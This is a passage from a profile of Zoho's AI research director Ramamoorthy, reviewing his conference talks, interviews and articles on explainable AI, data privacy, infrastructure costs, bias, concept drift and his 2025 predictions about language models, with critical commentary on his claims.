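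- In August, Hindustan Times' *‘We are not creating new jobs’* (2026) reported his view that AI and data-centre costs had slowed hiring across India's IT sector. Kanchwala, in *The Money That Would Have Gone To New Employees*, makes clear that he included Zoho.
- In October, when he told staff that they would not get their usual pay rise, he also said that Zoho had cut its marketing budget and that rapidly growing AI use was pushing up expenses, according to Prokerala.

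Vembu did not say how much of the increase came from Zia LLM, and some of it may have come from employees' own use of AI tools. Right-sizing makes each request cheaper, but as long as Zoho doesn't charge extra for requests, each one adds to its costs.

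## Where does he speak and write, and what does he argue?

Ramamoorthy presents Zoho's AI strategy at the company's conferences, at events for IT executives and in the trade press. In his Zoho staff profile, he said he travelled extensively for his role to meet customers and industry analysts. Most of his listeners buy business software or advise people who do, so his public arguments are usually also arguments for buying from Zoho.

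### On stage

He has appeared at Zoholics, Zoho's series of user conferences, in Amsterdam, Austin and Sydney. In Austin in 2024, he told Futurum Group that his "second colleague" on the AI work had joined only in 2015. He said any other big company might have bought another firm or hired a group of PhDs instead of leaving the job to an intern.

In May 2019, Ramamoorthy and colleagues spoke to a more technical audience at a USENIX conference in Santa Clara, California. They described the staffing, management and engineering problems of adding AI to products Zoho already sold. They also argued that AI for businesses needs a different strategy from AI for consumers, and explained what they had changed to get ordinary users to return to the AI features.

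One of those changes was probably to add explanations. In CXO Insight ME's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he recalled that the team's first AI release, for network monitoring, did not include reasons for its output, and even users inside ManageEngine did not appreciate it. Use went up once the team added explanations. He also said that at a predicted 60% chance of an outage he would alert his own teams, but at 80% he would probably have to warn customers too.

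He talks to executives more about basic IT maintenance than about AI models. In *The Road Ahead for AI and IT Management*, a presentation for the Canadian association CIOCAN, he listed shared passwords, unpatched software and badly configured permissions among the problems companies still have, and put "digital maturity" before "AI maturity".

### Articles and interviews

In his main bylined article, *AI Risks Losing Trust If It Does Not Offer Explanations* (Ramamoorthy, 2020), he argued that an AI tool should explain every automated decision and show how uncertain it is, and that a person should approve its decisions until the company has refined the process. He wrote that the tool should ideally be right at least 80% of the time. That is a weak test for rare events, because if one logon in 100 comes from an intruder, a tool that never raises an alert is right 99% of the time.

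The article first appeared in Analytics India Magazine. ManageEngine reprinted it, and at least three sites have carried it in all. In a shorter piece, *Editor's Question*, he wrote that machine learning turns fixed business processes into probabilistic ones, so companies have to rewrite them.

The article's introduction called him a product manager in March 2020. The AI in Business Podcast's *How an Established Enterprise Builds an AI Team* introduced him as Director of AI Research in September 2021, so he was probably promoted in the 18 months between the two. He had held his present title for almost three years by the time of the ITVARNews interview in June 2024.

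In India, Analytics India Magazine and the technology magazine Dataquest interviewed him around the time of the pandemic. His answers in the Analytics India Magazine interview and in Desai's interview for Dataquest, *Data is a key asset for modern-day organisations*, share long, nearly identical passages. He or the company probably supplied prepared text, so neither interview can be used to confirm the other. Analytics India Magazine's later feature on Zoho's success quotes only him and ends by praising the company. DT Next published a reported article in about 2024, but all three people it quotes work for the company.

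The Federal's *Can prompt engineering be a standalone career?*, from around the end of 2024, is based on an interview with him. AI drafted the article and editors revised it, so its paraphrases need some caution. Dataquest interviewed him again in August 2025. A month later, the news agency PTI distributed a short report, which Rediff published as *AI, LLMs & Critical Thinking* (2025).

Coverage abroad has come mainly from trade publications in the Middle East, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, often around a company event. It is sometimes admiring, as in Cybersecurity Asia's *ManageEngine's Commitment to AI*, whose interviewer met him around a ManageEngine conference in Singapore and called talking to a real expert "a breath of fresh air". The most independent reporting covers the launch of Zia LLM and includes some analysts' comparisons of Zoho's claims with other companies' models.

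Interviewers seldom check his figures, but they can be compared with one another. He told Dataquest that Zoho's AI handled 8 to 9 billion requests a month in 2024 and more than 16 billion a month in 2025. An undated biography from Entrepreneur India gives over 6 billion. These numbers fit the earlier figure of 5 billion and suggest steady growth. destinationCRM's count of 16 billion in half a year does not fit this pattern and may be a mislabelled monthly figure.

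### Margins, data and the place of AI

Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that software firms pay "a huge chunk of their profits" to data-centre providers and, increasingly, to the companies that supply their AI models. He gave this as Zoho's reason for deciding about 15 years ago to build its own data centres, and for training its own LLM.

A firm that rents everything has little defence when its suppliers raise their prices, but owning equipment doesn't protect Zoho when it needs to buy more. Prokerala reported a fourfold rise in server prices. After such a rise, 100 extra servers that used to cost, say, $10,000 each would cost $4 million instead of $1 million. A firm that rents would pay only the part of the increase that its supplier passed on. Zoho has also replaced some of its dependence on cloud companies with dependence on Nvidia.

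His second argument, which he made in the Futurum Group interview, is that companies can't accept a service that exposes their data to advertisers, because that data is their competitive advantage. He imagined a receipt-reading service that leaked its data. If a company's staff spent a lot at Starbucks, a rival coffee chain could target them with ads. He added that his phone might have data indicating he was borderline diabetic and still show him milkshake ads at 11 p.m.

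In CIOTechOutlook's *How Explainable AI, Causal Models, & Gen AI Integration are Reshaping Enterprise Analytics*, he turned this into a rule never to send data to the model provider. Zoho doesn't impose that rule on its customers, who can connect to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has said since 2023 that it does not, by default, train on data that businesses send through its API. Ramamoorthy objects that a customer can't see what the provider does with the data. But most customers can't see inside Zoho's data centres either, so they have to trust Zoho instead.

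He describes AI as "one of the pieces of the puzzle", like enterprise search or single sign-on, and said Zoho did not want to rename itself "Zoho.ai". He reasons that AI achieves little when a company's systems don't share information. He gave Dataquest the example of a business trip that needs two approvals, one for the travel and one for being on duty elsewhere, because the two systems aren't connected. Even Zoho, which owns its whole platform, took a long time to connect its systems when it automated legal and product support.

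He promoted AppOS, a Zoho framework that builds permissions and business rules into the apps that customers create with AI, which he called "vibe coding with brakes". He also advised Annand and Randall to move off spreadsheets and consolidate systems before investing in AI. Customers can follow this advice by buying a suite of connected applications, which Zoho sells. Other companies are trying to connect separate systems without replacing them. Futurum Group wrote in November 2026 about a product from Collate that gives AI agents a shared, machine-readable description of a company's business terms. If such products work well, customers will have less reason to buy everything from one supplier.

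Ramamoorthy said that Zia LLM was not India's "DeepSeek moment". DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025, at a much lower reported cost. He was right to reject the comparison, because Zoho's own performance claims were modest.

He told The Federal that some jobs would disappear but AI would create others, as social media had. He considered prompt engineering, the skill of writing good instructions for an AI model, a useful addition to other jobs but not a career in itself. In the Rediff report, he advised workers to try LLMs and learn where they help. He said refusing to do so was like competing for a project without using Google.

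### Bias, drift and the law

Ramamoorthy told Dataquest that Zoho had built guardrails into its LLM to prevent biased, racist or inappropriate output, but he gave no test results. Guardrails can catch an offensive sentence more easily than they can detect that a model gives one group of loan applicants lower scores.

When CIOTechOutlook asked how to keep models unbiased over time, he recommended explanations, which let experts see where a model works and where it doesn't. If an explanation shows that a postcode led to a loan refusal, a loan officer can object. But one explanation can't reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions, so the lender also has to compare results for different groups.

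He was more specific about concept drift, in which a model gets worse after release because the world no longer resembles its training data. For example, a security model trained on office workers may treat evening logons as suspicious, so it will raise many false alarms if the company later allows flexible hours. Retraining is expensive, so he recommended monitoring for drift and using active learning, in which people label selected cases, to help decide when to retrain. If staff checked 200 alerts a month and the share of false alarms rose from 10% to 30%, they would have good reason to retrain the model.

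He also said that developers had neglected explainability since the rise of LLMs. Often one model produces an answer and a second model explains it, but the explanation may not match how the first model reached the answer. He would prefer models that draw on knowledge graphs, which map how things are related, so that people can trace the reasoning. In the interview with Annand and Randall, he argued that smaller models are easier to explain. This is true of a spam filter that uses a few named variables, such as the age of a web domain, but much less true of an LLM with 7 billion parameters.

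Besides removing personal details from training data, he favours methods that need less data. He told CXO Insight ME that the team was investing in techniques that would let a customer adapt a model with as few as five to ten examples. Collecting less data reduces the harm from a leak and suits a company that has promised not to train on its customers' records.

His comments on law mostly concern privacy and security. In June 2024, he told ITVARNews that India lacked comprehensive data protection laws and that unclear rules discouraged companies from adopting AI. India had passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but it was not yet in force. According to The Federal, he later called the act a step in the right direction and asked for stronger cybersecurity rules against fraud that uses AI, including deepfakes.

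In an interview with CIO Influence, Ramamoorthy predicted that new AI laws would make companies' security chiefs responsible for making sure AI systems can be explained and audited. ManageEngine sells security and compliance software, so such laws would probably bring it business.

He appears to have taken no public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He came closest in the interview with Frost & Sullivan, who found him cautious about "overstated narratives" of full autonomy and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Vembu was more direct in Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu: Why India Needs An Independent AI Strategy* (2026), where he called predictions of catastrophe overstated and a global pause in AI development improbable.

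### Two predictions from 2025

In 2025, Ramamoorthy said that the "zero-to-one moment" for language models was gone. "Zero to one" is start-up jargon for creating something new rather than improving what exists, so he was in effect predicting gradual progress. He had told InfoKomputer, an Indonesian magazine, that the transformer, the design behind LLMs, dates from 2017 and that developers had since mostly added more data.

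The best argument in his favour is that the basic design has lasted. Tencent's Hy4, which Futurum Group covered in November 2026, has 770 billion parameters but still uses a design older than ChatGPT. The design, called "mixture of experts", uses only part of the model for each token.

The case against him is that improvements to an old design can still produce new abilities. Vembu's own change of mind supports this. In Fortune India's *Zoho's AI Gambit* (December 2025), he said the hype about AI taking over all software jobs had cooled and that this would not happen immediately. By late October 2026, according to Prokerala's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now*, he was warning that one person with AI could do the work of ten in any job done on a computer. His figure was a warning rather than a measurement, and he had just had to justify a pay freeze. But AI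 agents can now complete much longer and harder tasks on their own than they could in mid-2025.

Ramamoorthy was largely right about the design of the models, but if he meant that their abilities would grow only gradually, he was wrong. His view also suited Zoho, which was promoting small models of an established design and stood to lose more from another breakthrough than from slow progress.

He also predicted that model providers would move into business applications within a year. OpenAI had sold a version of ChatGPT for companies since August 2023, so the prediction was new only if he meant software for particular kinds of work. If he did, he was right, as Anthropic released plug-ins in early 2026 that adapted its Claude Cowork agent to legal, sales and finance work. That November, Futurum Group described Shirudo, a product from Cisco and OpenAI in which AI agents write temporary defences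 against an attack until a permanent fix is ready. Shirudo is weaker evidence because it came later and OpenAI worked with an established supplier.

A model provider that moves into a market may not take it over. Workiva, which makes financial-reporting software, increased its revenue by 19% in the second quarter of 2026, and Forrester reported early that year that Zoho's revenue was still growing. But competition may take time to reduce revenue, because business customers often sign contracts for a year or more. A model provider also doesn't need to build its own sales or accounting system to compete. If its agents can use the records in Zoho's applications, employees may do their work in the provider's assistant and seldom open Zoho. Ramamoorthy's forecast strengthens his case for training Zia LLM, because a software firm that rents its models could be paying a future competitor.
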